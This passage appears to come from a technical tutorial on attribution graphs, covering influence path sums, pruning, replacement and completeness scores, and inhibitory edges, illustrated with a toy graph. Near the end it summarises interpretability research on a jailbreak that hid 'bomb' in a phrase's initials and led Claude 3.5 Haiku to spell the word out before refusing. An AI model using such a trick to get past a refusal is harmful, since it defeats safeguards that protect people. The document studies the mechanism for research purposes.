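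The main CAGE experiments compared it with five methods that count only the direct contribution of prompt tokens, on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. CAGE improved the explanations by 40% on average and by as much as 134%. These results support following paths through intermediate text, but they don't separate the benefit of doing so from the effect of how CAGE treats negative weights.

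### One divisor for the whole graph

Scaling each node's inputs separately isn't the only way to keep path sums under control. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, build a graph over the image patches and words that a vision-language model processes, including the reasoning it writes before its answer. They keep only positive contributions, then divide the entire matrix by its largest entry. The sum over paths is

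R = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

where Ŵ is the scaled matrix and γ is a factor that weights each path according to its length. This is Katz's formula for status in social networks. As with CAGE, the graph has no cycles, so the series ends and the formula is exact.

One example strongly supports counting every path. The answer to a question depends on an officer's cap, which affects the answer through intermediate words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Tracing only the path with the highest attribution moved it up to 51st, and adding all the paths moved it up to 2nd.

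With a single divisor, however, the random-walk reading no longer applies, since a node's inputs can sum to more or less than 1. The ranking can also depend on edges that have nothing to do with the answer. In the toy graph with the negative edge set to 0, the largest edge is 10, so with γ = 1 the scores are 0.3 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.92 for e. Adding an edge of weight 100 that doesn't lead to y reduces the scores for a and b by a factor of ten, to 0.03 and 0.08. The score for e, the token that supplies all of y, falls by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0092, because both of its paths have two steps, so e moves from first place to last.

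The effective discount therefore depends on the largest entry as well as on γ. Choosing a smaller γ has the same effect. With γ = 0.5 and no extra edge, e scores 0.23, below b's 0.4. Yuan and colleagues don't apply their method to transcoder features. Their edges measure how far one token's contribution points in the direction of another token's update, which may keep the entries within a narrower range. Instead of ranking tokens by R alone, they multiply a token's outgoing total by 1 plus its incoming total, which raises the scores of tokens that many paths run through.

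They evaluated the method by removing or restoring the top-ranked tokens and measuring the change in the likelihood of the original response. It beat seven other attribution methods on six benchmarks. Overall, the improvement was 7.1% when restoring image and text tokens together and 18.0% when removing them. But the methods differ in much more than their scaling, so the comparison doesn't show whether per-node shares would have done better or worse.

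### Transcoder graphs for image generation

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds graphs for image generation that are closer to the language-model graphs. It trains transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in a few steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and step, so influence comes from that feature's row of the path sum rather than from an average over output tokens weighted by their probabilities.

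Mazur and colleagues keep the signs of attributions while they need an exact account. Before they drop any edge, the attributions into the target sum to its preactivation minus a constant that collects the biases and similar terms. They use absolute values to decide what to explore and keep. While building the graph, they score an unexplored feature by the absolute values of its edges into explored features, weighting each edge by how strongly the explored feature influences the target. To prune, they rank nodes by the summed strength of all their paths to the target, then rank edges by a normalised score.

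Attribution graphs explain a feature's preactivation rather than its activation, so a graph can also have an inactive feature as its target. The target's preactivation is then negative, and dividing each signed effect by it would give a negative share to an input that pushes the feature towards its threshold. Using absolute values avoids this, but the shares no longer distinguish inputs that keep the feature off from those that push it on, which is usually the reason for studying an inactive feature.

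The order of summing and taking absolute values matters too. A graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because each feature appears once for every position where it is active. Mazur and colleagues reduce this number roughly tenfold by summing each feature's edges over positions before pruning. If a feature contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another, the combined edge is 0, whereas taking absolute values first would give 10. They note that aggregation can hide such cancellations. The ranking used for pruning is unsigned, but it is computed after this signed sum.

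They also rank text and image nodes in separate lists, each with its own cut-off, so neither stream crowds out the other. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with their image patches, which scored too low relative to the text. They rescaled the image scores according to how much the response's likelihood fell when they masked the image or the text.

### When "influence" has a sign

Some authors also use "influence" for signed quantities. Ameisen and colleagues describe influence as unsigned when they compare it with ablations, but the "residual-direct influence" in their discussion of virtual weights is a feature's activation times its virtual weight, and can be negative. Walker and Ewetz use "raw influence" for their attribution scores before they remove the negative ones. Díaz's indirect influences, from the section on total effects, can also be negative.

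The formula (I − A)⁻¹ − I looks the same in all these settings, so it doesn't reveal which convention a program uses. Running the toy graph through the program does. The score for a on y identifies the convention:

| Score for a | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 6/11 | took absolute values and scaled each node's inputs |
| 3/11 | set negative edges to 0 and scaled each node's inputs |
| −9/11 | kept the signs and divided by preactivations |
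| 0, with e at 5/11 | kept the signs but divided by the sum of absolute values |
| 0, with every other node at 0 | multiplied by the output weights on the wrong side |
| −45 | used raw edge weights without any scaling |

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna and colleagues keep the influence calculation in graph.py, separate from the code that computes the edges, so the calculation can be tested on a hand-made matrix without loading a model.

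## Pruning and graph scores built on influence

Ameisen and colleagues use influence both to prune a graph to a readable size and to score how much of it runs through features rather than error nodes.

### Nodes first, then edges

Pruning nodes takes three steps:

1. Compute every node's influence on the outputs.
2. Sort the nodes from most to least influential and add up their influences in that order.
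3. Keep nodes as long as this running total stays within a chosen share of the sum over all nodes, by default 0.8.

In the toy graph the influences are 1 for e, 8/11 for b and 6/11 for a, which sum to 25/11. The running total is 44% after e, 76% after b and 100% after a, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps e and b and drops a. Outputs have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero and they would always rank last. A working program therefore has to exempt them from the cut.

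The edge step starts from the smaller graph. The algorithm rescales each node's remaining incoming edges to sum to 1, recomputes the influences, and scores each edge:

edge score = normalised weight × influence of the target

For an output node it uses the token's probability in place of the influence. In terms of the random walk, the score is the chance that a walk uses the edge. If no node had been dropped and y had a probability of 1, the toy graph's edges would score as follows:

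| Edge | Normalised weight | Influence of target | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b → y | 8/11 | 1 | 8/11 |
| e → a | 1 | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| e → b | 10/16 | 8/11 | 5/11 |
| a → y | 3/11 | 1 | 3/11 |
| a → b | 6/16 | 8/11 | 3/11 |

The algorithm then keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a second threshold. This threshold has to be high, because the algorithm keeps or drops each edge separately. At 0.7 it would keep the first three edges in the table and drop the other two, leaving node a with an incoming edge but no outgoing one.

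Ameisen and colleagues keep about 80% of the influence in the node step and about 98% of what remains in the edge step. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. The PyPI page for the *circuit-tracer* package lists defaults of 0.8 and 0.98, while Hanna and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.95 in their example code.

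With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, although the factors depend on the length of the prompt. The node step probably accounts for most of the reduction in edges. Keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves about a hundredth of the node pairs, so if the surviving nodes are as densely connected as the rest, the edge step only cuts the number of edges by another factor of five.

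### What 80% of influence means

The threshold applies to the sum of the node influences, which equals the average number of steps in a random walk, not 1. Keeping 80% of that sum doesn't keep 80% of the output score or 80% of the paths.

In the toy graph, pruning keeps e and b, which hold 76% of the total influence, and removes a, the feature whose ablation changes y the most. Because 6/11 of the walks pass through a, only 5/11 (45%) stay within the kept nodes. The remaining graph is the chain e→b→y, with an edge of +10 into b, whose value is 4, and an edge of +8 into y, whose value is 11.

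Long chains make the problem worse. Suppose a token acts on the output through nine features in a row, each the only input of the next. All ten nodes have influence 1, so a threshold of 0.8 removes two of them, and no complete path is left. Real graphs usually have several similar features at each step, so pruning tends to remove some of them and still leave a complete path.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds can be read as a percentage of lost influence only "very roughly speaking". They show how the result varies for one prompt, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG":

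| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score, defined below, measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. When scoring a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues treat the pruned nodes as errors. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes about three quarters of the remaining nodes and lowers the score by 0.17. Lowering it again to 0.7 removes only 28 more nodes but lowers the score by another 0.12.

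Training the transcoder to activate fewer features can also make a graph smaller. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with pruning on GPT-2 and found that combining the two worked better than using either alone. They recommend training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

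In terms of influence, the replacement score from the previous section is

R = (summed influence of tokens) / (summed influence of tokens and error nodes)

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper on training cross-layer transcoders, describes it as the fraction of path influence from the tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. Taken literally, this would always be 1, because error nodes have no incoming edges, so no path from a token can pass through one. The denominator also has to include the paths that start at error nodes.

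The completeness score works one node at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each by the node's own influence I:

C = Σ_t I_t · (non-error share of t's inputs) / Σ_t I_t

Suppose that the transcoder in the toy graph misses part of what e does, so that 4 of the 10 units on the edge from e to b come from an error node instead. Feature b now receives +6 from e, +4 from the error node and −6 from a, so its activation is still 4 and y is still 11. The error node supplies 4/16 of b's absolute input, so its influence is 4/16 × 8/11 = 2/11. The token e has the remaining influence, which makes the replacement score 9/11, or about 0.82.

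For completeness, only b has an error among its inputs:

| Node | Influence | Non-error share |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6/11 | 1 |
| b | 8/11 | 12/16 |
| y | 1 | 1 |

The weighted average is 23/25, or 0.92, when it includes y with its probability of 1 as the weight, as in the edge step. The definition in words doesn't specify whether the average includes outputs. Without y the score would be 6/7, or about 0.86, so a program's convention matters when comparing its scores with published ones.

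Completeness gives partial credit, in the words of Ameisen and colleagues, whereas the replacement score rewards complete explanations. They compared a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder, each with 10 million features, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
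| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. The random walk explains how this can happen. A walk that reaches an error node stops there, so it hits at most one. If outputs count as nodes, completeness is the share of all steps that land on something other than an error, which gives

C = 1 − (1 − R) / L

where L is the average number of steps in a walk. The toy graph confirms this: 1 − (2/11) / (25/11) = 0.92.

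With the published scores, the formula gives L ≈ 2 for the cross-layer graph and L ≈ 2.9 for the per-layer graph. A walk has a similar chance of reaching an error node at each step in both graphs (20% and 22%), but the per-layer walks have more steps. On this prompt, most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage therefore comes from its shorter paths. A cross-layer transcoder that collapses a real multi-step computation into one step would get a higher replacement score as a result.

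### Average path length

Ameisen and colleagues measure path length directly as well. For each length ℓ, they add up the influence of all paths from tokens to the output with at most ℓ edges:

P_ℓ = Σ_e (I + A + A² + … + A^ℓ)[y, e]

Here I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over all tokens e. Dividing P_ℓ by its final value, which equals the replacement score, gives the share of token influence that arrives within ℓ steps. The average path length is the average number of edges per path, with each path weighted by its influence.

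In the toy graph without the error node, P₁ is 0, P₂ is 8/11 and P₃ is 1. The average path length is 2 × 8/11 + 3 × 3/11 = 25/11, or about 2.27. This equals the sum of the influences because every walk ends at a token. When a graph has error nodes, the two numbers can differ because the average path length leaves out walks that end at errors. With the error node feeding b, the average over the remaining paths is 21/9, or about 2.33, while the sum of the influences is still 25/11.

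This measure was used for the earlier averages of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph of the capital-city analogy. Path length also changes the effect of a node threshold. In a graph with longer paths, the influences have a larger sum, spread over more steps, so 80% of that sum covers a different part of the computation.

### What the scores miss without signs

All of these measures start from absolute values, so a high replacement score doesn't show that errors have little effect on the output. In the toy graph with the error node, the replacement score is 0.82, but without the error node, b would receive 6 − 6 = 0 and y would fall from 11 to 3. The signed total effects are +8 for the error node and +3 for e. Influence ranks e higher because it counts e's support for b and a's suppression of b as two contributions, although they cancel.

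The score can also be too low. Suppose the edge from e to b is 10 again and b has two error nodes among its inputs, one contributing +4 and the other −4. They take up 8/24 of b's normalised input, and the replacement score falls to 25/33, or about 0.76. Removing both errors would leave y at 11.

Completeness has the same weakness because it uses the same normalised inputs. Average path length doesn't distinguish paths that support the output from paths that oppose it. In the toy graph, the three-step path e→a→b→y has 3/11 of the influence and raises the average, but its signed contribution is −12.

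An unsigned share can still be a useful first step. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before saying "accountant". They found features for the planned word and measured how much of the influence between the inputs and the output passed through them. The share tended to be higher when a model correctly chose "an", but was never large. For "a", the pattern was weaker and reversed. The measure couldn't show whether the planning features supported the right article, so they also set the features to zero, which made the models worse at choosing "an".

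### Comparing scores between graphs

Having more active features can improve a transcoder's replacement score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes the extreme case, in which every MLP neuron is a node. The error nodes are then zero and the score is 1.0, but the graph is far too dense to read.

Zhuo and colleagues found a milder form of the effect. They trained four versions of a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and scored graphs for the same 100 prompts. The versions differed in how they decide which features may be active:

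| Version | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, shared freely between layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU thresholds | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Total shared over a batch of tokens | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The JumpReLU version came second on both scores, although it was the worst at reconstructing the MLP outputs, leaving 32% of their variance unexplained, compared with 27% for the best version. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high replacement score to its extra active features, which add paths for influence that avoid the errors. In the cleaner comparison, between the two versions with 360 features, letting layers share their budget raised replacement by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

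Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues tested per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output. At the same sparsity, these had lower reconstruction errors than ordinary per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores were generally no better. The researchers suspect that the linear connection carries errors forward from earlier layers.

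Pruning also lowers the scores, so a pruned graph's score isn't comparable with a full graph's. Ameisen and colleagues compare transcoders on unpruned graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also uses unpruned graphs, and reports both scores for 300 conversations of two to six turns. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores hand-picked subgraphs with Neuronpedia's versions of the scores, which give credit only to features that a user has grouped. Ameisen and colleagues don't score their simplified diagrams, because these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

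### Building only the important part of a graph

Pruning a full graph wastes work, because computing the edges into each feature takes a backward pass, and pruning then discards most of the features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph adaptively:

1. Compute the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating features whose inputs are still unknown as errors.
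3. Compute the edges into the most influential of these unexplored features, then return to step 2.
4. Stop after a set number of features.

In the toy graph, b has a score of 8/11 and a has 3/11 from the edges into y, so the algorithm explores b first. The edges into b then raise a's score to 6/11. If the limit were one feature, the algorithm would stop here, and 6 of every 11 walks would end at a, whose inputs it never computed.

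These estimates can only rise as the graph grows, because exploring a feature adds walks and removes none. The algorithm therefore underestimates the importance of features that affect the output mostly through unexplored features, and may never explore them. The influence that stops at unexplored features is a useful check on how much is missing.

### Edges between groups of features

Ameisen and colleagues group features with the same role by hand into supernodes, such as the three "digital" features in the acronym example. They tried clustering features by decoder vectors or by the graph's edges, but found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

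An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. For a source group S and a target group T,

edge(S→T) = Σ_t x_t · (Σ_s A[t, s]) / Σ_t x_t

where t runs over the members of T, s runs over the members of S, A[t, s] is a normalised edge, and x_t is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. Members that get most of their input from their own group count for less, since they reveal little about what drives the group.

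For example, a and b could form one group in the version of the toy graph where a supports b with an edge of +6. Feature a gets all its input from e, so x_a is 1. Feature b gets 10/16 of its input from e and the rest from a, so x_b is 10/16. The edge from e to the group is then (1 × 1 + 10/16 × 10/16) / (1 + 10/16), or about 0.86, while a plain average would give 0.81.

Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Grouping a and b in the original toy graph would break this rule and remove the edge of −6 between them from the diagram.

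## Negative edges: reading inhibition

Influence and the graph scores built on it ignore signs, so a reader has to check the signed edges to see whether a feature supports or opposes something. Negative edges are harder to read than positive ones because a fully inhibited feature does not appear in the graph.

### Between two active features

The edge of −6 from a to b means that b's preactivation is 6 lower than it would be if a contributed nothing and b's other inputs stayed the same. Feature b is still active, at 4 instead of 10. Every negative edge between two active features means that the target is active, but weaker than it would be without the source's direct contribution.

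An edge's sign always comes from its virtual weight, because a transcoder feature's activation is never negative. As Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out, the residual part of that weight is the same on every prompt, so a feature that inhibits another through the residual stream does so wherever both are active. Attention heads can outweigh this inhibition on a given prompt. For example, if the residual part of the weight from a to b is −1.5 and a head adds +2, the edge is positive.

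A default graph includes only active features, which also limits how much inhibition it can show between them. Feature b receives 10 from e, so b stays in the graph only if a subtracts less than 10. In general, the negative edges into an active feature must add up to less than its positive inputs and bias, or it would not have passed its threshold. The graph therefore leaves out any inhibition strong enough to switch its target off.

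### Into an output score

A negative edge to an output node lowers that token's score, with no threshold involved. On the Michael Jordan prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence, the two routes that Ameisen and colleagues found have opposite effects on the "football" score. The route from "plays" and "sport" raises it, and the basketball features lower it through negative edges.

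A lower score doesn't always mean a lower probability. The model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

so each token's probability depends on all the other scores. Suppose "basketball", "football" and "tennis" are the only candidates, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The probability of "football" is then 0.24. The table compares two features that could have contributed to these scores:

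| What the feature adds | p("football") without it | p("football") with it |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to "basketball", −1 to "football" | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| +2 to "basketball" only | 0.58 | 0.24 |

One feature has a negative edge to "football" but doubles its probability, because it lowers "basketball" even more. The other has no edge to "football" but more than halves its probability. It is safest to read the difference between a feature's edges to two tokens, because the ratio of the tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. A feature that adds 2 to the score of "basketball" and subtracts 1 from that of "football" multiplies the odds of basketball over football by e³, or about 20.

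Some tools also measure token scores relative to the vocabulary average, as Hanna and Ameisen do. If a feature raises the score of "football" by 0.5 and the average token's score by 1.5, its edge to "football" is −1, even though it increased the raw score.

Negative output edges often come from features that promote a different output. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" correctly, GPT-2 has to choose a number above 11. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. It suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones. Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it broke off a harmful answer. One group of refusal features lowered the score of "However" because it promoted a different opening for the refusal, "I". The negative edge to "However" therefore came from features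 that support refusing.

Late layers of the same model also contain features that are typically active just before a particular token, such as "Austin", and have strong negative weights to that token. The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

Selection also affects output nodes, though less severely than features. Graphs include only the most likely tokens, so if a feature suppresses a token strongly enough, the graph can omit both the token and the negative edge that would explain its absence.

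### The sign of a path

A path's sign is the product of the signs of its edges. One negative edge makes the path's effect negative and two make it positive, because inhibiting an inhibitor reduces its inhibition of the target.

To see this in the toy graph, add a feature c with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of −1 to a. To keep a at 4, raise the edge from e to a to +6. Feature c has one outgoing edge, −2, but two paths to y:

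| Path | Negative edges | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|
| c→a→y | 1 | 2 × (−1) × 0.75 = −1.5 |
| c→a→b→y | 2 | 2 × (−1) × (−1.5) × 2 = +6 |

The total effect of c on y is +4.5. Ablating c raises a to 6, lowers b to 1 and reduces y from 11 to 6.5, as predicted. So c supports y even though its only outgoing edge is negative.

Counting paths or edges can't determine the net sign of c's effect on y, because there is one path of each sign. The net sign also depends on the sizes of edges that don't involve c. If each unit of b added only 0.4 to y, the longer path would contribute +1.2 and the total would be −0.3, so c's net effect would become negative even though no edge had changed sign. In a large graph, the net sign has to come from the signed total effect, computed with virtual weights or with shares of the preactivation.

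Nodes a, b and y form what biologists who study gene regulation call a feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. They call the loop coherent if both routes have the same sign and incoherent if the signs differ. The "Dallas" example from the start is coherent, because "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". The loop formed by a, b and y is incoherent. A count of triangles that ignores signs would group both kinds together, although the direction of the effect of ablating the source is predictable only in the coherent case.

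### When inhibition succeeds

If the edge from e to a rises from +4 to +8 and all the virtual weights stay the same, feature a has an activation of 8 and subtracts 12 from feature b's preactivation. That preactivation is then 10 − 12 = −2, so b's activation is zero and y is 0.75 × 8 = 6.

The default graph leaves out b because b is inactive. It shows only a chain, with an edge of +8 from e to a and one of +6 from a to y. Ablating a raises y to 20, because b then receives its full input of 10 from e. Based on the graph alone, we would expect y to fall to zero, since a appears to be its only support.

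The table shows how the picture changes as a's activation grows:

| Activation of a | Edge a → b | b | y | y after ablating a, from the graph | Actual y after ablating a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 7 | 15.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | −6 | 4 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | −9 | 1 | 6.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | missing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The graph describes a's effect on y exactly as long as b is active. Once b is inactive, the graph omits the largest inhibitory effect in the computation, and a's total effect on y in the graph changes from −13.5 to +6. In the earlier steering problem, the researcher caused the change that the graph missed by pushing an active feature below its threshold. Here b was already inactive on the original prompt, and nothing in the graph points to it.

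Computing influence doesn't reveal the gap, whether we take absolute values or set negative values to 0, because both conventions use only the edges that are present. Summing incoming edges doesn't reveal it either, since the inputs to a and y still sum correctly to 8 and 6.

### The known-entity circuit

A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer. The name is unknown, and the model apologises that it can't find a record of him. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The graph for "Basketball" can't show why the model didn't apologise, because some of the features behind the apology are inactive on that prompt.

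Anthropic's researchers therefore began with Batkin. In the graph for the apology, some features promote the name of a sport, but a stronger pathway leads to the apology through a group of "can't answer" features. These are active when the model says that it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. They receive positive input from features active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a generic feature for first names. The "can't answer" features are thus on by default, and something has to turn them off before the model will answer.

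The researchers then built a graph for the Jordan prompt with the "can't answer" features as its targets. All of these features were inactive or more weakly active than on the Batkin prompt. The graph had inhibitory edges into them from features for known answers and known entities, which the Michael Jordan features activate.

Interventions in the model partly supported the circuit. When the researchers switched on the known-answer and known-entity features for the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. Most of the interesting effects also required intervention strengths well above the features' original activations, which suggested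 to the researchers that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain one kind of hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features, presumably because the name was familiar to the model but the answer wasn't. Suppressing the known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough made the model refuse. For a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features were active, and the model responded that it couldn't name a paper. Activating them made it invent one.

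Earlier, Ferrando (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it did know. The Haiku graphs suggest a possible mechanism, in which recognising an entity inhibits a default refusal.

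### Finding the silent features

The main obstacle is the number of candidate nodes. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features has 200 million possible nodes on a twenty-token prompt, and about 2,000 of them are active. Ameisen and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with the inactive ones.

Comparing two contrasting prompts, which differ in one respect as the Jordan and Batkin prompts do, narrows the search. The researchers focused on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. In the toy example, a second prompt that activates b equally but leaves a inactive would give b an activation of 10 and y a score of 20, and b would enter the list. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy to be central to many analyses. Researchers have to guess what the model might have done instead, and the strategy misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts.

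*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar contrast to study what happens when researchers insert a concept into a model's internal state, comparing these runs with control runs where they insert nothing. It identifies "gate" transcoder features that are active in the control runs and suppressed after the insertion, when the model's responses become more assertive. One gate responds to tokens that come before an emphatic "no". A graph of the run with the inserted concept would omit any gate whose activation had fallen to zero. However, the link between the gates and the model's introspective tendency is a hypothesis, and a fall in activation alone doesn't show which features caused it.

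Researchers can add silent features to the graph by hand if they already suspect which ones matter. The usual formula gives each feature's incoming edges and takes one backward pass per feature. In the toy graph with e→a at +8, adding b reveals its inputs of +10 and −12. Ameisen and colleagues point out that needing a hypothesis removes one of the main attractions of attribution graphs, that researchers can explore them without one.

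A silent node also needs special handling:

- Its outgoing edges are all zero, because its activation is zero. Its influence on the output is therefore zero, and pruning would remove it again unless the program exempts it.
- Giving it ordinary outgoing virtual weights in the matrix inverse makes the prediction wrong. The total effect of a on y would be 8 × (0.75 − 3) = −18, which predicts that y rises from 6 to 24 when a is removed. The true value is 20, because the first 2 of the 12 units that b regains only bring it back to its threshold.
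- The reliable procedure is to recompute b from its preactivation, as −2 + 12 = 10, and then recompute y.

The third proposal is to look for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to search without a hypothesis. If h_t is a silent feature's preactivation, θ_t its threshold and T(s→t) the total effect of an active feature s on that preactivation, the condition is

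h_t − T(s→t) > θ_t

For a and b, this is −2 + 12 = 10, which is above zero, so b qualifies. Computing the edges into every silent feature would take about 200 million backward passes on the twenty-token prompt. Ablating each active node in turn and recording which features become active takes only about 2,000 runs.

This search misses redundant inhibition. Suppose a second feature also subtracted 12 from b's preactivation. The preactivation would be −14, and ablating either inhibitor alone would raise it only to −2, so b would stay inactive. Finding such cases requires ablating pairs of nodes, and 2,000 nodes form about 2 million pairs. The known-entity circuit could have this property, because more than one group of features inhibits "can't answer". Some of the features that do become active in the search will have no effect on the output, so a researcher would still have to rank them by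 how much they would change the output.

A feature can be silent because it is suppressed or because it has little positive input, and the edges into it are needed to tell which, whichever method finds the feature. For example, suppose two features have thresholds at zero and preactivations of −2. The first has inputs of +10 and −12, and the second has a single input of −2. Removing the negative inputs activates only the first feature, so only the first was suppressed.

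A lack of excitation appears to explain part of a jailbreak that Anthropic's researchers studied. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase, and Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word before it refused. To find out why it didn't refuse immediately, the researchers compared the prompt with a direct request. Two plausible refusal-related features were active on the spelled-out word, but at only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activations on the direct request. The comparison suggested that these features lacked excitation because the model hadn't yet combined the features for "bomb" with those for a request for instructions. Consistent with this, activating a feature for making a bomb at that position switched on "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately.

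In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still listed as open the general problem of identifying which suppressive edges matter. They noted that attribution graphs explain why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another.

### Why averages over many prompts miss inhibition

Global weights may reveal inhibition that single-prompt graphs miss, since the virtual weight from a to b is −1.5 whether or not b is active. But these weights are subject to the interference described earlier, so researchers have to filter them. Ameisen and colleagues use two filters based on joint activity. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's activation over a large body of text, counting only the places where the target is active, and multiplies the result by the weight. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), the scaled weight described earlier, also accounts for how strongly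 the target is active.

Both filters fail on strong inhibition. Suppose that b receives 10 from other features at every token, and that a has an activation of 4 at half of the tokens and zero at the rest. The table varies the virtual weight from a to b:

| Virtual weight a → b | b when a is active | Reduction in b | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 | 2 | −1 | −0.89 |
| −1.5 | 4 | 6 | −3 | −1.71 |
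| −2 | 2 | 8 | −4 | −1.33 |
| −2.4 | 0.4 | 9.6 | −4.8 | −0.37 |
| −3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As the inhibition gets stronger, TWERA first grows in magnitude, then shrinks. ERA tracks the inhibition correctly until b falls silent, then drops to zero. At a weight of −3, a switches b off completely at half of all tokens, and both measures are zero, as if the connection were unused. Positive weights don't have this problem, because excitation makes a and b active together more often. With a weight of +1.5, TWERA would be about +3.7, more than twice its magnitude at −1.5.

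The failure also appears in real weights. In their sample from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the virtual weights of all connections with those between features that are ever active together. Large negative weights were noticeably rarer among the jointly active pairs. If two features are never active together, that suggests a positive weight between them is interference, but a negative weight could be either interference or the reason the target stays off. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filters based on co-occurrence will miss cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

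*Circuit Insights* (2025) raises a broader objection to TWERA. Its values can differ greatly from the original transcoder weights and depend on the dataset that supplies the activation statistics, which limits its reliability as a weight-based method. For example, an inhibitory weight scores zero if the dataset contains only texts where the inhibitor fully suppresses the target, but the same weight would score negative if texts were added where the target stays active despite the inhibitor.

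Mazur and colleagues compared two ways of choosing features to correct image generators' colour prior, their tendency to give an object a default colour. Features chosen from the attribution graph corrected the prior more often than features chosen by co-activation and destroyed the object less often, though they still destroyed a third of the objects on SD3.5-medium. The comparison favours edges over co-activation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inhibitory edges.

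A better average for inhibition would measure how much the target changes when the source is removed. In the table this would be half the reduction in b, or 5 for a weight of −3, since a is active at half of the tokens. Calculating it requires the preactivations of silent features, which the encoder already computes. But with millions of features, calculating it for every pair is impractical, so researchers would first need another way to choose candidate pairs.

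Measuring edges by ablation also changes what the signs mean, and some papers reverse the terms. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) studies models trained on gene activity in individual cells and classes 65% to 89% of the edges between their features as inhibitory, meaning that removing the source lowers the target. In an attribution graph these would be positive effects, so most of the edges it calls inhibitory show features supporting one another. Suppression in the usual sense can account for at most the remaining 11% to 35% of edges. The paper links the lowest inhibitory share, 65.5% in a model called scGPT, to more competition and suppression between features.

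## How well path sums predict interventions

Total effects and influence describe the local replacement model. Only experiments can show whether they also predict the effect of changing a feature in the original model. Different experiments test different quantities.

### Three ways to change a feature

To intervene on a feature, researchers give it a new activation and replace its old contribution to the MLP outputs with the new one. The library that Hanna and colleagues released offers three ways to treat the rest of the model:

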